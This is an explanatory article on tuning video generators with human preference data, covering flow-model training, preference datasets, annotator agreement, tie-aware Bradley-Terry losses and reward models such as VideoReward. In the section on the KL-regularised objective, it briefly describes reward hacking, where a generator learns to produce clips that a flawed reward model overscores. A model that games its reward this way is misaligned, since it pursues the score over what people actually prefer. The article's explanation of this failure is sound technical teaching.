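# Human preference alignment of video generation models and how far it generalises

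## What does it mean to steer a video generator with human preferences?

A video generator is a model that produces a video from a text prompt, an image or both. To align one with human preferences, developers show people pairs of generated videos, record which one they prefer, and use the answers to change what the generator produces. Developers do this late in the process, after the model has learned from a huge collection of web video what videos look like in general, but not which videos people would want for a given prompt.

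*GenRM-Flow* (2026), a paper on scoring generated videos, calls alignment the field's next bottleneck now that raw fidelity is high. Users' complaints roughly fit that description. In *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 test of four current generators (Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0), the Chinese trade outlet DoNews describes launch demonstrations that all look like Hollywood films. Working creators, however, complain about a lead character whose face changes between shots, noodles that twist unconvincingly on the chopsticks and shop signs full of garbled text.

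### How a flow model makes a video

Most current generators are flow models or use the closely related diffusion method. Training a flow model starts from a real video, $x_0$, and a sample of pure random noise of the same size, $x_1$. (In practice $x_0$ is a compressed version of the video, not its pixels.) The training procedure mixes the two in proportions set by a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

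At $t=0$ the mixture is the clean video and at $t=1$ it is all noise. The direction from the video to the noise, $v = x_1 - x_0$, is called the velocity. The model receives the mixture, $t$ and the prompt, and predicts $v$. Its training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocity.

If one number in the video is 0.8 and the noise value is −0.4, then halfway between them the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. A model that predicts this velocity can undo the noise, since 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8. To make a new video, the model starts from fresh noise at $t=1$, predicts a velocity, takes a small step against it, and predicts again from the result, until it reaches $t=0$. The steps have to be small because many different videos could have produced the same noisy mixture, and a squared-error loss makes the best prediction an average over all of them.

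This loss has no explicit term for smooth motion, and there is good evidence that it does little to enforce it. In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) took 35,000 training videos, added noise to each at one of a hundred levels, and measured a generator's loss. They then shuffled the frames of each video at random and measured again. A model that kept track of movement should do much worse on the shuffled videos. Over roughly the first sixty steps of generation, counting from pure noise, the loss barely changed between the two versions, and a separate test indicated that the video's coarse motion takes shape during those steps. The same paper shows the resulting errors, such as a jogger who steps on the same leg again and again and a hula hoop that passes through a woman's body. Jogging is common in the training data, so more data may not fully solve the problem. Chefer and colleagues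 fixed much of it without human preferences, by having the model predict motion alongside appearance, so better movement in a preference-tuned model is not necessarily due to the preference tuning.

A model that imitates web video also tends towards what *Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), calls the "average" web video, which is blurred, carelessly framed and often static. Small movements are also safer to generate, because they leave less room for visible errors. Something similar probably applies to following the prompt. If someone asks for a dog that would fill three percent of the frame, leaving it out adds little to the squared error but matters a great deal to that person.

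### One prompt, two clips

Suppose the prompt is "a woman jogs along a beach at sunset with a dog beside her", and a generator returns two clips. Clip A is sharp and beautifully lit, but the woman lands twice in a row on the same leg and there is no dog. Clip B is slightly blurry, but her legs alternate properly and the dog is there. A rater who has to pick one clip overall must weigh A's sharpness against B's correct motion and the presence of the dog. If the rater instead judges separately the three qualities that developers most often distinguish, A can win on visual quality (how the frames look) and B on motion quality (how things move) and text alignment (how well the video matches the prompt). The two clips and the label recording the rater's judgment form a preference pair.

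A single comparison provides little information, so a reward model needs many of them. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, which covers the whole pipeline, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used twelve generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and hired annotators to compare them in 182,000 pairs on those three qualities. A reward model trained on such labels learns to score videos so that the preferred clip in a pair tends to score higher. It can then score clips that no person has seen.

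Developers can then train the generator directly on a fixed set of pairs, as direct preference optimization (DPO) does; have it produce new videos during training and reinforce the ones that score well; or leave its weights unchanged and use the scores to adjust each video as it is generated. For the jogging prompt, each method should produce clips like B more often if motion and the dog count more toward the total score than sharpness.

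Finally, people compare videos again, now from the tuned generator and the original. Liu and colleagues gave both generators the same random seeds and had two annotators judge each case, with a third to settle disagreements. This human evaluation is easy to skip because the reward model can compute a win rate automatically, as the share of comparisons in which it scores the tuned generator's video above the original's. But in these experiments the reward model had also relabelled the pairs used to train the generator. A high automatic win rate therefore shows that the generator has learned to make videos the reward model scores highly, and new human judgments are needed to show whether people prefer them too.

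Public voting provides a check from outside the developer's pipeline. On the website Arena, visitors see videos from two anonymous generators side by side and vote for one. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical report on its generator, reports that the model had 1450 points in Arena's text-to-video ranking in April 2026, 79 ahead of the runner-up, based on 2,702 votes. If the points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the model would win only about 61 percent of direct comparisons with the runner-up. On 5 November, however, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led both of Arena's video rankings, according to DoNews.

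### The shared objective

Most of these methods pursue the same goal, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $p_\theta$ gives the probability of each video under the generator in training. The reference model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the generator as it was before preference tuning. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which is zero when the two generators produce every video with the same probability and grows as the tuned one moves away from the reference. The generator is therefore trained to score well on average while staying close to the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

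The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$p^*(x_0\mid y)\;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid y)\,\exp\!\big(r(x_0,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce clips A and B, and B scores one point higher. With $\beta = 10$, the tuned generator makes B about 1.1 times as often as A. With $\beta = 1$ it makes B 2.7 times as often, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 22,000 times as often. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the generator close to the reference model, while a small one pushes it toward the clips with the highest scores. If the score is wrong about some clips, the generator will learn to produce those that score higher than they should, a failure known as reward hacking.

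The formula multiplies the reference model's existing probabilities, so a video that the reference model would never produce stays at zero. Ideal preference tuning therefore changes only how often a generator does things it can already do, though real training only approximates this. The formula also weights clips by their score, regardless of why they score well. If clips with good motion have golden light more often, and the reward model has learned to score golden light highly, then tuning will make golden light more common, even though nobody asked the raters about lighting.

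### Where the method came from

The method is older than video generators. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions, had already shown that the reward could come from people's comparisons instead of a hand-written rule. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made the approach famous for language models. A version with 1.3 billion parameters followed instructions better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, as *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes. Image generators came next, and by 2024 Stable Diffusion 3's training included a round of DPO, according to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024). The first video work, with systems such as InstructVideo, T2V-Turbo and VADER, dates from late 2023 and 2024. These systems tuned generators that made short, low-resolution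 clips, and they relied on image reward models, which learn from preferences between still images and judge a video frame by frame.

### Why video is harder

Unlike a still image, a video can go wrong over time. Small errors in single frames build up, and a face that shifts imperceptibly from one frame to the next may look like a different person by the end. Li and colleagues list this accumulation first among the difficulties peculiar to video. It also weakens the feedback, because a rater who prefers one clip to another is judging several seconds of footage and doesn't say which moment decided it. The generator also produces each clip through many denoising steps, and a single score at the end doesn't show which steps caused the errors.

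Motion and appearance are also hard to change separately. A video generator stores both in the same compressed representation, so training it to produce a new movement can also alter a person's face or clothes, and training it to keep the face steady can make the movement stiffer. The representation is compressed in time as well as space, which makes fine details of movement harder to adjust in later training.

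Annotation and computing both add to the cost of alignment. With clips of about five seconds, watching both videos in each of Liu and colleagues' 182,000 pairs once takes some 500 hours, and three annotators looked at each pair. Computing is the larger expense for methods that generate new videos throughout training. The hardware that Li and colleagues list for preference and reward methods of all kinds ranges from two graphics processors for VADER to 64 more powerful ones for DenseDPO, a 2025 variant of DPO.

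The most important difficulty for what follows is that improving one quality of a video can make another worse. Liu and colleagues show this with a method that steers a trained generator using weighted scores. When they put all the weight on text alignment, the steered videos beat the unsteered ones on text alignment in 70 percent of comparisons, but on motion quality in only 46 percent, slightly worse than with no steering. When they split the weight between visual and motion quality, the steered videos won 93 percent of comparisons on motion quality and 27 percent on text alignment. The reward model judged the videos in both cases, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but a quirk of scoring is unlikely to explain such a large swing.

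Smoothness and liveliness also conflict, since the easiest way to avoid jerky motion is to move less. VBench, an automatic test suite for generated video, scores the two separately. In VBench results collected by Li and colleagues, two methods score almost the same for smoothness (98.9 and 98.6) but very differently for the amount of motion (16.7 and 96.0). The methods start from different generators, so the gap isn't purely an effect of tuning. *GeoFlow* (2026) tunes generators to keep the three-dimensional geometry of a scene consistent. After tuning, the average displacement of pixels between frames fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The paper argues that much of the earlier movement was wobbling backgrounds and melting objects, and a vision-language model instructed to discount such faults gave the tuned videos the best score for dynamics. The argument is reasonable, but that score is also an automatic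 measure, and viewers might still find the tuned videos a bit static.

### Four kinds of generalisation

To say that preference alignment "generalises" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim of generalisation is that the improvement holds for new raters and new prompts. Liu and colleagues used professional annotators trained on written guidelines. People who have never read those guidelines may weigh sharpness against movement differently, and their prompts may be very different from those in the training set.

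The effect might also carry over to new generators, but preference data becomes outdated as generators improve. The newest Kling model in that dataset is version 1.5, from September 2024; version 4.0 opened to all users in October 2026. A reward model that learned from the faults of old generators may be useless once those faults are gone. VideoScore, an earlier reward model, picked the human favourite in 72 percent of untied pairs from mostly older generators, but in 50 percent of pairs from newer ones, which is chance level.

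A more ambitious hope is that tuning also improves, or at least doesn't harm, qualities that raters weren't asked to judge. Convincing emotion is one such quality. Physics is only partly one, because the guidelines of Liu and colleagues list natural physical laws among six points under motion quality. The age, sex and skin colour of the people depicted are also examples. A prompt for "a doctor" leaves them open, and tuning on preferences between clips can shift all three unnoticed.

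Human-like perception of social scenes is a separate topic because it concerns models that analyse videos rather than generate them. These models, called video encoders, turn a video into a list of numbers. Researchers can test whether an encoder represents two scenes as similar when people see them as similar, for instance by showing people three clips and asking which is the odd one out. Matching human judgments closely does not enable an encoder to generate video. Likewise, a generator could produce a quarrel or an embrace that every rater likes without representing the scene as a person would.

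## How are people's preferences between videos collected?

Liu and colleagues built a dataset often called VideoAlign, after their project. It is a good main example because the same annotators both compared its videos and scored them one at a time.

### Building the pairs

Liu and colleagues took prompts from the internet, sorted them into eight categories (animals, architecture, food, people, plants, scenes, vehicles and objects) and had GPT-4o expand them. They then removed repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe prompts and ran the remaining 16,000 through their own rewriting tool. These prompts are probably more detailed and uniform than what people type into a video generator.

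The twelve generators date from June 2023 to September 2024. The six newest supplied about four fifths of the clips annotators saw, and the average video appears in three or four pairs. The two clips in a pair always come from different generators, so they can differ in resolution (from 384 × 672 to 768 × 1408 pixels) and length (from three to six seconds). A preference for one clip may therefore partly be a preference for one generator's resolution or typical look. These differences also make the pairs easier to judge than the pairs a reward model will later be used to rank, which come from a single generator and look much more alike.

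### One pair, three answers

In the earlier jogging example, clip A is sharp but has the faulty stride and no dog, while clip B is slightly blurry but correct. An annotator watches both and chooses "A wins", "ties" or "B wins" for each of the three qualities.

Visual quality covers only what a still frame could show: whether the image is plausible, sharp, detailed, attractive and free of disturbing content. Clip A wins on this criterion. Motion quality covers steadiness from frame to frame, agreement with physical laws, grace, clean edges around moving things, how clear the movement is and how much of it there is. Clip B wins here because of the legs. The annotator gives only one answer for all of these aspects of motion, even when a clip is steady because hardly anything in it moves. Text alignment covers the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement, and Clip B wins because of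 the dog.

The annotator also scores each clip from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. Clip A might get 4, 2 and 2, and clip B might get 3, 4 and 5.

Two other annotators judge the pair independently. Suppose one of them was watching the sunset, missed the legs and called the motion a tie. An additional reviewer then resolves the disagreement, and the final label is A, B, B. The label doesn't show how large the differences were, that a missing dog decided the third answer, or that the annotators disagreed about the second.

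Liu and colleagues did not ask the annotators which clip was better overall. They later averaged the three scores with equal weights, so they, rather than the annotators, decided that two wins for B outweigh one for A. They did ask about overall quality for a separate benchmark of 26,500 pairs, which they used only to test reward models.

The results on that benchmark also indicate how often annotators saw no difference. A program that scores videos at random does best by calling every pair a tie, so its accuracy is roughly the share of ties. By this estimate, annotators called a tie in about 59 percent of pairs for motion quality, 47 percent for visual quality and 37 percent for text alignment. If they had been forced to pick a winner, more than half of the motion quality labels would probably have been close to random.

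### Ratings, reasons and checklists

Earlier datasets had other designs, which are still used today. The datasets themselves are outdated because their clips come from generators that nobody would choose now.

The simplest method is to rate each video by itself. For *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for 33,600 clips from eleven generators, most of them two seconds long. Raters marked each clip as bad, average or good on visual quality, consistency over time, amount of motion, match with the prompt, and agreement with facts and common sense. They later reviewed the best clips and raised some to a fourth level, "perfect". The dataset also includes 4,000 real videos, which received the top mark in every aspect without being rated.

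Ratings are efficient because a person watches each video once, and any two rated videos can then be compared, even if they were made for different prompts. But a scale with three or four steps loses small differences. Liu and colleagues note that annotators who give two videos the same score can often still tell which is better. Liu and colleagues' reward models also learned more from the comparisons than from the scores. Ratings also depend on how strict the rater is. While collecting ratings, He and colleagues had to correct several raters who gave high scores to poor videos. Strictness matters much less in a comparison, because a lenient rater is lenient towards both videos.

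Neither a score nor a comparison records why a video did badly. For *LiFT*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) therefore had annotators write a reason for each rating of good, normal or bad, and collected about 10,000 such annotations. A written reason can distinguish a deformed hand from a blurred background when both might be rated "bad" for fidelity. Writing reasons takes longer, and many of them probably contain little information. Some comments from the reward model trained on them amount to "Basically correct," though others are specific (a cashier's hand is "severely deformed").

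The labels in that dataset also come partly from a model. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on half of the data, used it to label the other half, and had annotators choose between the model's label and the original where the two differed. They later used a final version of the model to label samples they had discarded at the start, and restored those that passed a review. This surely removed some careless mistakes, but it may also have shifted the labels towards those the model could easily predict.

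Checklists collect more detail with less writing. For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade 33,000 videos on scales such as "very clear" to "completely blurry". They then split each scale into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the video very clear?", "Is it clear?", "Is it not blurry?" and "Is it not completely blurry?" The 64 questions produced about two million answers.

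Separate answers let researchers check which qualities correlate with overall preference. Xu and colleagues compared the answers with people's choices between videos and found that being preferred had a correlation of 0.34 with completely realistic movement and −0.08 with highly dynamic movement. People in this data tended to prefer realistic movement, but not more movement. This may be partly because the three generators (CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora) handled large movements badly. A dataset with only overall preferences would not show this pattern, and a generator tuned on it could become more static without anyone knowing why.

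### Labels from a model

All of these designs need human raters, who are expensive. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. For each of 14,000 prompts, they gathered four videos, sometimes including a real one, and had GPT-4V score each video from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the prompt and on its quality. They then turned the scores into comparisons to create VideoPrefer, a dataset of 135,000 preference labels on 54,000 videos.

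To justify this, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on videos that people had already judged. It matched the human labels 69.65 percent of the time, and they note that earlier studies found about 70 percent agreement between qualified human annotators. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those studies used different material. The test also covered only how well a video matched its text, so it provides no evidence about how well GPT-4V judges motion, which it had to do from still frames.

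Even when the percentages are equal, human and model labels contain different kinds of errors. When three people label a pair, their mistakes are partly independent, so a majority vote removes some of them. If GPT-4V is biased towards saturated colours, the bias will affect all 135,000 labels, and a reward model trained on them will learn it as if it were a human preference. Model labels are a reasonable way to get a lot of rough data about prompt-following, but a poor basis for claims about what viewers like.

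### How far annotators agree

The datasets differ in who did the judging and in how their makers checked the labels.

| Dataset | Who judged | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign (Liu and colleagues) | Trained professional annotators | Three per pair; a reviewer settles disagreements |
| VideoScore (He and colleagues) | 20 raters, mostly graduate students | Two agreement trials, then spot checks |
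| LiFT (Wang and colleagues) | 10 students, some of them co-authors | Correction with the help of a reward model |
| VisionReward (Xu and colleagues) | Trained staff of an annotation company | 89 percent consistency on yes-or-no answers |
| VideoPrefer (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4V | 70 percent match with human labels |

The 89 percent agreement for VisionReward is high partly because of how Xu and colleagues count it. If one annotator calls a video "clear" and another calls it "normal", one step lower, they disagree on the scale but give the same answer to three of the four yes-or-no questions about clarity. Agreement on these answers can therefore be high even when annotators often choose different grades.

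Measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement between raters, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the second trial for VideoScore, with 100 videos, raters gave matching scores for visual quality 79 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.09. This can happen when most videos get the same rating, because raters will then often match by chance. Kappa was also very low for match with the prompt (0.13) and slightly negative for factual consistency (−0.09), but it was about 0.56 for consistency over time and amount of motion. He and colleagues considered the agreement sufficient and went ahead. That seems fair for consistency over time and amount of motion, but it is hard to defend for visual quality and factual consistency on the second trial alone, although a smaller first trial had given better figures.

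*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of two designs. Five annotators labelled the same videos twice, once by passing or failing each video and once by comparing pairs. They agreed 77 percent of the time on single videos and 55 percent on pairs. These percentages exaggerate the gap, because a pass-or-fail question has only two answers while the comparison presumably also allowed ties. Alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, was still higher for single videos, at 0.49 against 0.35 for pairs.

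Lian and colleagues blame pairs of similar quality, where annotators have to decide something that has no clear answer. Research on reward models in general often assumes the same thing. The simulated annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) choose the better of two answers with probability

$$\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta r}}$$

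where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and $\beta$ describes how careful the annotator is. With $\beta=1$, an annotator is right 95 percent of the time when the difference is 3, 73 percent of the time when it is 1, and half the time when there is none. If real annotators behave like this, many of the "errors" in a video dataset concern pairs where a mistake does little harm.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), also about reward models in general, distinguishes labels that are one step too strong or too weak from arbitrary labels given by tired or inattentive annotators. Arbitrary labels are worse because they can turn a clear win into a clear loss. Using additional annotators, as in VideoAlign, helps with arbitrary labels but not with a bias that all the annotators share.

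Lian and colleagues used their pass-or-fail design to label 250,000 videos for deformed subjects, physical plausibility and match with the prompt. They then treated every video that passed as better than every video that failed, even when the two had different prompts, and drew 350,000 pairs of a winner and a loser. No person compared most of these pairs. The method also can't rank two failures, even if one has a slightly odd finger and the other a melting face. Lian and colleagues concede that for some qualities a pass only means that a video has cleared a subjective threshold, so two passing videos may differ a lot.

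Their result is good evidence that people agree more on simple questions, but weaker evidence that such questions give better data, since annotators would also agree almost perfectly on something as uninformative as whether a video is in black and white. Pass or fail seems better for judging visible defects. A comparison that allows ties probably captures more of what matters when annotators judge beauty or which of two decent clips is more pleasant to watch, and the lower agreement may partly reflect real differences in taste.

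### Questions that nobody asked

A reward model can learn directly only about what annotators were asked to judge, and the lists of criteria have some surprising gaps. VisionReward's checklist for still images has four questions about the emotional response an image evokes and others about faces, hands and bodies. Its checklist for video has four questions about how much the camera moves but none on those topics, so annotators aren't asked, for example, whether a smile looks real.

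The criteria for VideoAlign, LiFT and SoliReward do not include convincing emotion either, though it can affect judgements indirectly. If the prompt mentions a crying child, a clip in which the child isn't crying fails on text alignment, and a frozen or distorted face may count against visual or motion quality. But a clip in which the child cries unconvincingly could pass on every criterion. No criterion covers whether people in a scene respond to each other in a way that makes sense, so a clip that gets this wrong could also pass.

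Annotators also did not judge what kind of people a video shows when the prompt doesn't specify. If they preferred clips with younger people, as raters of still images may, that preference would be mixed into the visual quality label along with sharpness and colour. It would be hard to detect afterwards, because Liu, Wang, Xu and their colleagues describe their annotators by training or occupation, not by age, sex or country.

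### Public arenas

Video arenas remove the criteria altogether, since visitors simply vote for one of two anonymous clips. The votes become ratings through the Elo formula, in which generator $i$, with rating $R_i$, beats generator $j$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

In the original Elo method, each vote moves points from the loser to the winner, and more points if the result was a surprise. The alternative, fitting a Bradley-Terry model, is to collect all the votes and find the ratings that make them most probable, so the order of the votes makes no difference.

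Suppose generator X wins 60 percent of its votes against Y, and Y wins 70 percent against Z. The formula puts X about 70 points above Y, and Y about 147 points above Z. It also predicts that X would win 78 percent of votes against Z, even if voters have never compared the two. An arena can therefore rank dozens of generators without comparing every pair. Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating of 1450 on one arena can't be compared with 1450 on another.

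Ratings become more precise with more votes. Seedance 2.0's rating in April 2026 was based on 2,702 votes. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so its 79-point lead was too large to be due to chance. By November, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led the ranking. The main advantage of arenas over a fixed dataset like VideoAlign is that they keep up with new releases.

The formula's weakness is that it ranks every generator on a single scale. If X is better at people and Y is better at landscapes, their order depends on what visitors happened to ask for that month. Votes also don't record why someone preferred a video, and the voters are self-selected. They are probably more interested in AI video than the average viewer, and may be more impressed by a difficult camera movement.

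Researchers have nevertheless used arena votes as test data. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on two benchmarks, one of which, GenAI-Bench, consists of about 1,900 video pairs with votes from the site GenAI-Arena. Each pair has a single label for overall quality, so the benchmark can show whether a reward model agrees with voters, but not which aspect of the videos it misjudges when it disagrees.

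Hiding the generators' names may not be enough to make a vote blind, either. Before showing clips to raters, He and colleagues cropped the watermark out of every clip from the generator Pika. Someone who watches a lot of generated video may still recognise a generator from its colours or camera movement.

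## How does a reward model learn to predict those preferences?

A reward model learns to score videos from people's verdicts on pairs of videos, without being given correct scores. Its developers therefore choose a formula that turns the two videos' scores into probabilities for "A wins", "tie" and "B wins". They then train the model to give scores that make the actual verdicts as probable as possible.

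### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, ignores ties. Each video has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins three times out of four. To keep strengths positive, the model outputs a score $r$, and the strength is $e^r$:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

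Video arenas use the same curve in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

If the verdicts are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

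When both clips have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the winner is two points ahead and rises to 2.13 if the winner is two points behind. The slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes the scores apart, is 0.12 when the winner is two points ahead and 0.88 when it is two points behind. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the annotator, including those the annotator mislabelled.

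The loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores, and both clips in a pair share a prompt. This means training never compares clips from different prompts. If a beach clip scores higher than a kitchen clip, that is weak evidence that people would like it more.

### Making room for ties

This formula has no place for a tie, although annotators often call one. Liu and colleagues therefore used an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number $\theta\ge 1$ that sets how readily people call a tie:

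$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}$$

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A})}$$

These three probabilities add up to 1. With $a = e^{r_A}$ and $b = e^{r_B}$, their numerators over the tie's denominator are $\theta a^2+ab$, $\theta b^2+ab$ and $(\theta^2-1)ab$. These sum to $\theta a^2+\theta b^2+(\theta^2+1)ab$, which equals the expanded denominator.

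With $\theta=1$, ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to the original one. For larger $\theta$, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the win probability is the Bradley-Terry curve shifted by a constant, $\sigma(r_A-r_B-\log\theta)$. Liu and colleagues chose $\theta=5$ by experiment, so A must score 1.6 points higher than B to have an even chance of winning outright. If the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is two in three. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, A wins 35 percent of the time, ties 58 percent and loses 7 percent. With a gap of 3, the figures are 80, 19 and 1 percent.

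The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual verdict. A tie is most probable when the gap between the two scores is zero, so training on a tied label pulls the scores together, which nothing in the plain version does.

Leaving ties out also distorts the scores of other pairs. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved that a plain Bradley-Terry model underestimates the gaps between scores when annotators have to pick a winner and flip a coin whenever they see no difference. By their formula, with $\theta=5$, the model estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.58 and a true gap of 3 as 2.15. Discarding the ties makes the model overestimate the gaps instead. At a true gap of 1, A wins about five times as often as B among the decided pairs, so the model estimates a gap of 1.6. These figures assume that people behave as Rao and Kupper's formula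 describes, and Liu, Ge and Zhu tested their correction on ties labelled by language models, not by people.

### Inside VideoReward

Liu and colleagues trained their reward model, VideoReward, starting from Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters that can already take in video and text together.

VideoReward takes two frames per second from a clip, at roughly 448 × 448 pixels, so a five-second clip becomes ten frames. Liu and colleagues found that a fixed rate gave better judgments of motion than a fixed number of frames. With a fixed number, the same walk would look slower in a three-second clip than in a six-second one, because the frames would be closer together in time. But a jogger takes roughly two and a half steps per second, so even at two frames per second, the faulty stride in the earlier example could easily fall between frames.

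The model's input starts with the video frames. Next come written criteria for visual quality and a special token, which collects the information for that score. Criteria for motion quality and a second token follow, then criteria for text alignment, the prompt and a third token. Each position in this sequence can use only what comes before it. The model turns each special token into a list of numbers, and a single linear layer, shared by all three, converts each list into a score. The written instructions specify a rating from 0 to 10, but the model never writes one, and the score can be any number.

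A more common design reads all the scores from the last token, which comes after the prompt. The same clip can then get different visual quality scores with different prompts, which Liu and colleagues call context leakage. In the jogging example, the missing dog might lower clip A's visual quality score. VideoReward prevents this by placing the prompt after the tokens for visual and motion quality. But if someone asks for grainy footage in the style of a 1920s newsreel, the visual quality score can't reflect that the grain was intentional.

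### What each choice added

The same annotators had both compared and rated the videos, so Liu and colleagues could test which kind of label trains a better reward model. They trained one model on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss and another on the 1-to-5 ratings with a squared-error loss, the method He and colleagues had used for VideoScore. They repeated this with increasing shares of the data and tested both models on held-out pairs with new prompts. Both models improved with more data, but the one trained on comparisons did better at every data size.

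The test slightly favours training on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model for the same task, picking the better of two videos. Results on the separate benchmark of 26,500 pairs are more mixed. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly, first with ties included and then without.

| Version | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
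| Random scores | 47.4 / 49.9 | 59.1 / 49.6 | 37.3 / 50.4 |
| Ratings | 54.2 / 73.6 | 61.2 / 65.6 | 52.6 / 71.0 |
| Comparisons, no ties | 52.3 / 77.1 | 59.4 / 73.5 | 53.1 / 71.6 |
| Comparisons with ties | 60.5 / 76.3 | 64.6 / 72.4 | 53.6 / 72.1 |
| The same, with separate tokens | 59.7 / 75.7 | 66.0 / 74.7 | 53.8 / 72.2 |

When one video is clearly better, a reward model trained on comparisons predicts motion preferences much more accurately than one trained on ratings (73.5 against 65.6 percent), but it is only slightly more accurate for text alignment. This may be because raters can easily mark down a video on a five-point scale if it lacks the dog the prompt asked for, while a slightly stiff walk is easier to notice next to a better one.

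When ties are counted, the plain comparison model is less accurate than the ratings model on visual and motion quality. On motion it scores 59.4 percent, no better than calling every pair a tie. It does worse because it gives the two videos in many tied pairs very different scores, as if one had clearly won. The version with ties gives most of these pairs nearly equal scores, which adds eight points of accuracy on visual quality and five on motion. It is about one point less accurate on decided pairs for both qualities. That small loss is worth accepting in a score that will later steer a generator, since a spurious gap would train the generator to pursue differences that people don't see.

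The separate tokens made less difference. Accuracy rose by a point or two on motion and fell slightly on visual quality, and differences this small could be noise. The reason to use separate tokens is to prevent context leakage, not to make the model more accurate.

### Reasoning before scoring

VideoReward gives a score without reasons, and that score may depend on a shortcut, such as the typical colours of a generator whose clips often win. Several newer reward models therefore write an analysis of the video before they score it. One of them, *VideoScore2* (2025), reports the best average across several benchmarks outside its training data, though it doesn't lead on every one.

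Many of these models write the score at the end of their analysis. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, argue that this makes training harder. Standard training treats the possible scores as unrelated words, so it penalises writing 4 instead of 5 about as much as writing 1. In reinforcement learning, the whole text gets a single reward, which doesn't show whether the analysis or the final number was wrong. Their model, DeScore, writes an analysis first, then uses a special token and a small extra layer to produce the score. The Bradley-Terry loss trains this score directly. During training they hide the analysis in some examples so that the score can't depend on the text alone.

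Wang, Li and colleagues compared three versions built on the same eight-billion-parameter model, using 22,000 pairs that people had labelled for text alignment. On decided pairs in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, the version without reasoning was right 59 percent of the time, the version that writes its score 71 percent and DeScore 77 percent. VideoReward was right 72 percent of the time. Part of DeScore's lead may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the analyses it learned from. A cleaner test in the same paper added only analyses written by the base model, which raised accuracy from 59 to 65 percent. Good reasoning was not enough by itself. When the last stage left out the Bradley-Terry loss and rewarded only the analysis, accuracy fell from 77 to 65 percent.

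A reward model with a fixed limit on frames has to skip much of a long video and may miss the moment that matters. *VR-Thinker* (2025) addresses this problem with a model that reasons with frames as well as words and has no preset limit on how many frames it can use.

Another option is to set the criteria before the model receives the video. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a rubric of weighted criteria from the prompt alone, so that a bad video can't lead to softer criteria. The aim is to prevent "scalar drift", in which scores bunch together or shift with the wording of the request. An untrained vision-language model asked for scores from 1 to 5 gave an average of 4.75 and tied 182 of 240 pairs. Averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the number it wrote, removed all but one tie. Adding a rubric then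 nearly doubled the spread of the scores, but accuracy on the pairs fell from 80 to 75 percent, so a wider spread isn't better in itself.

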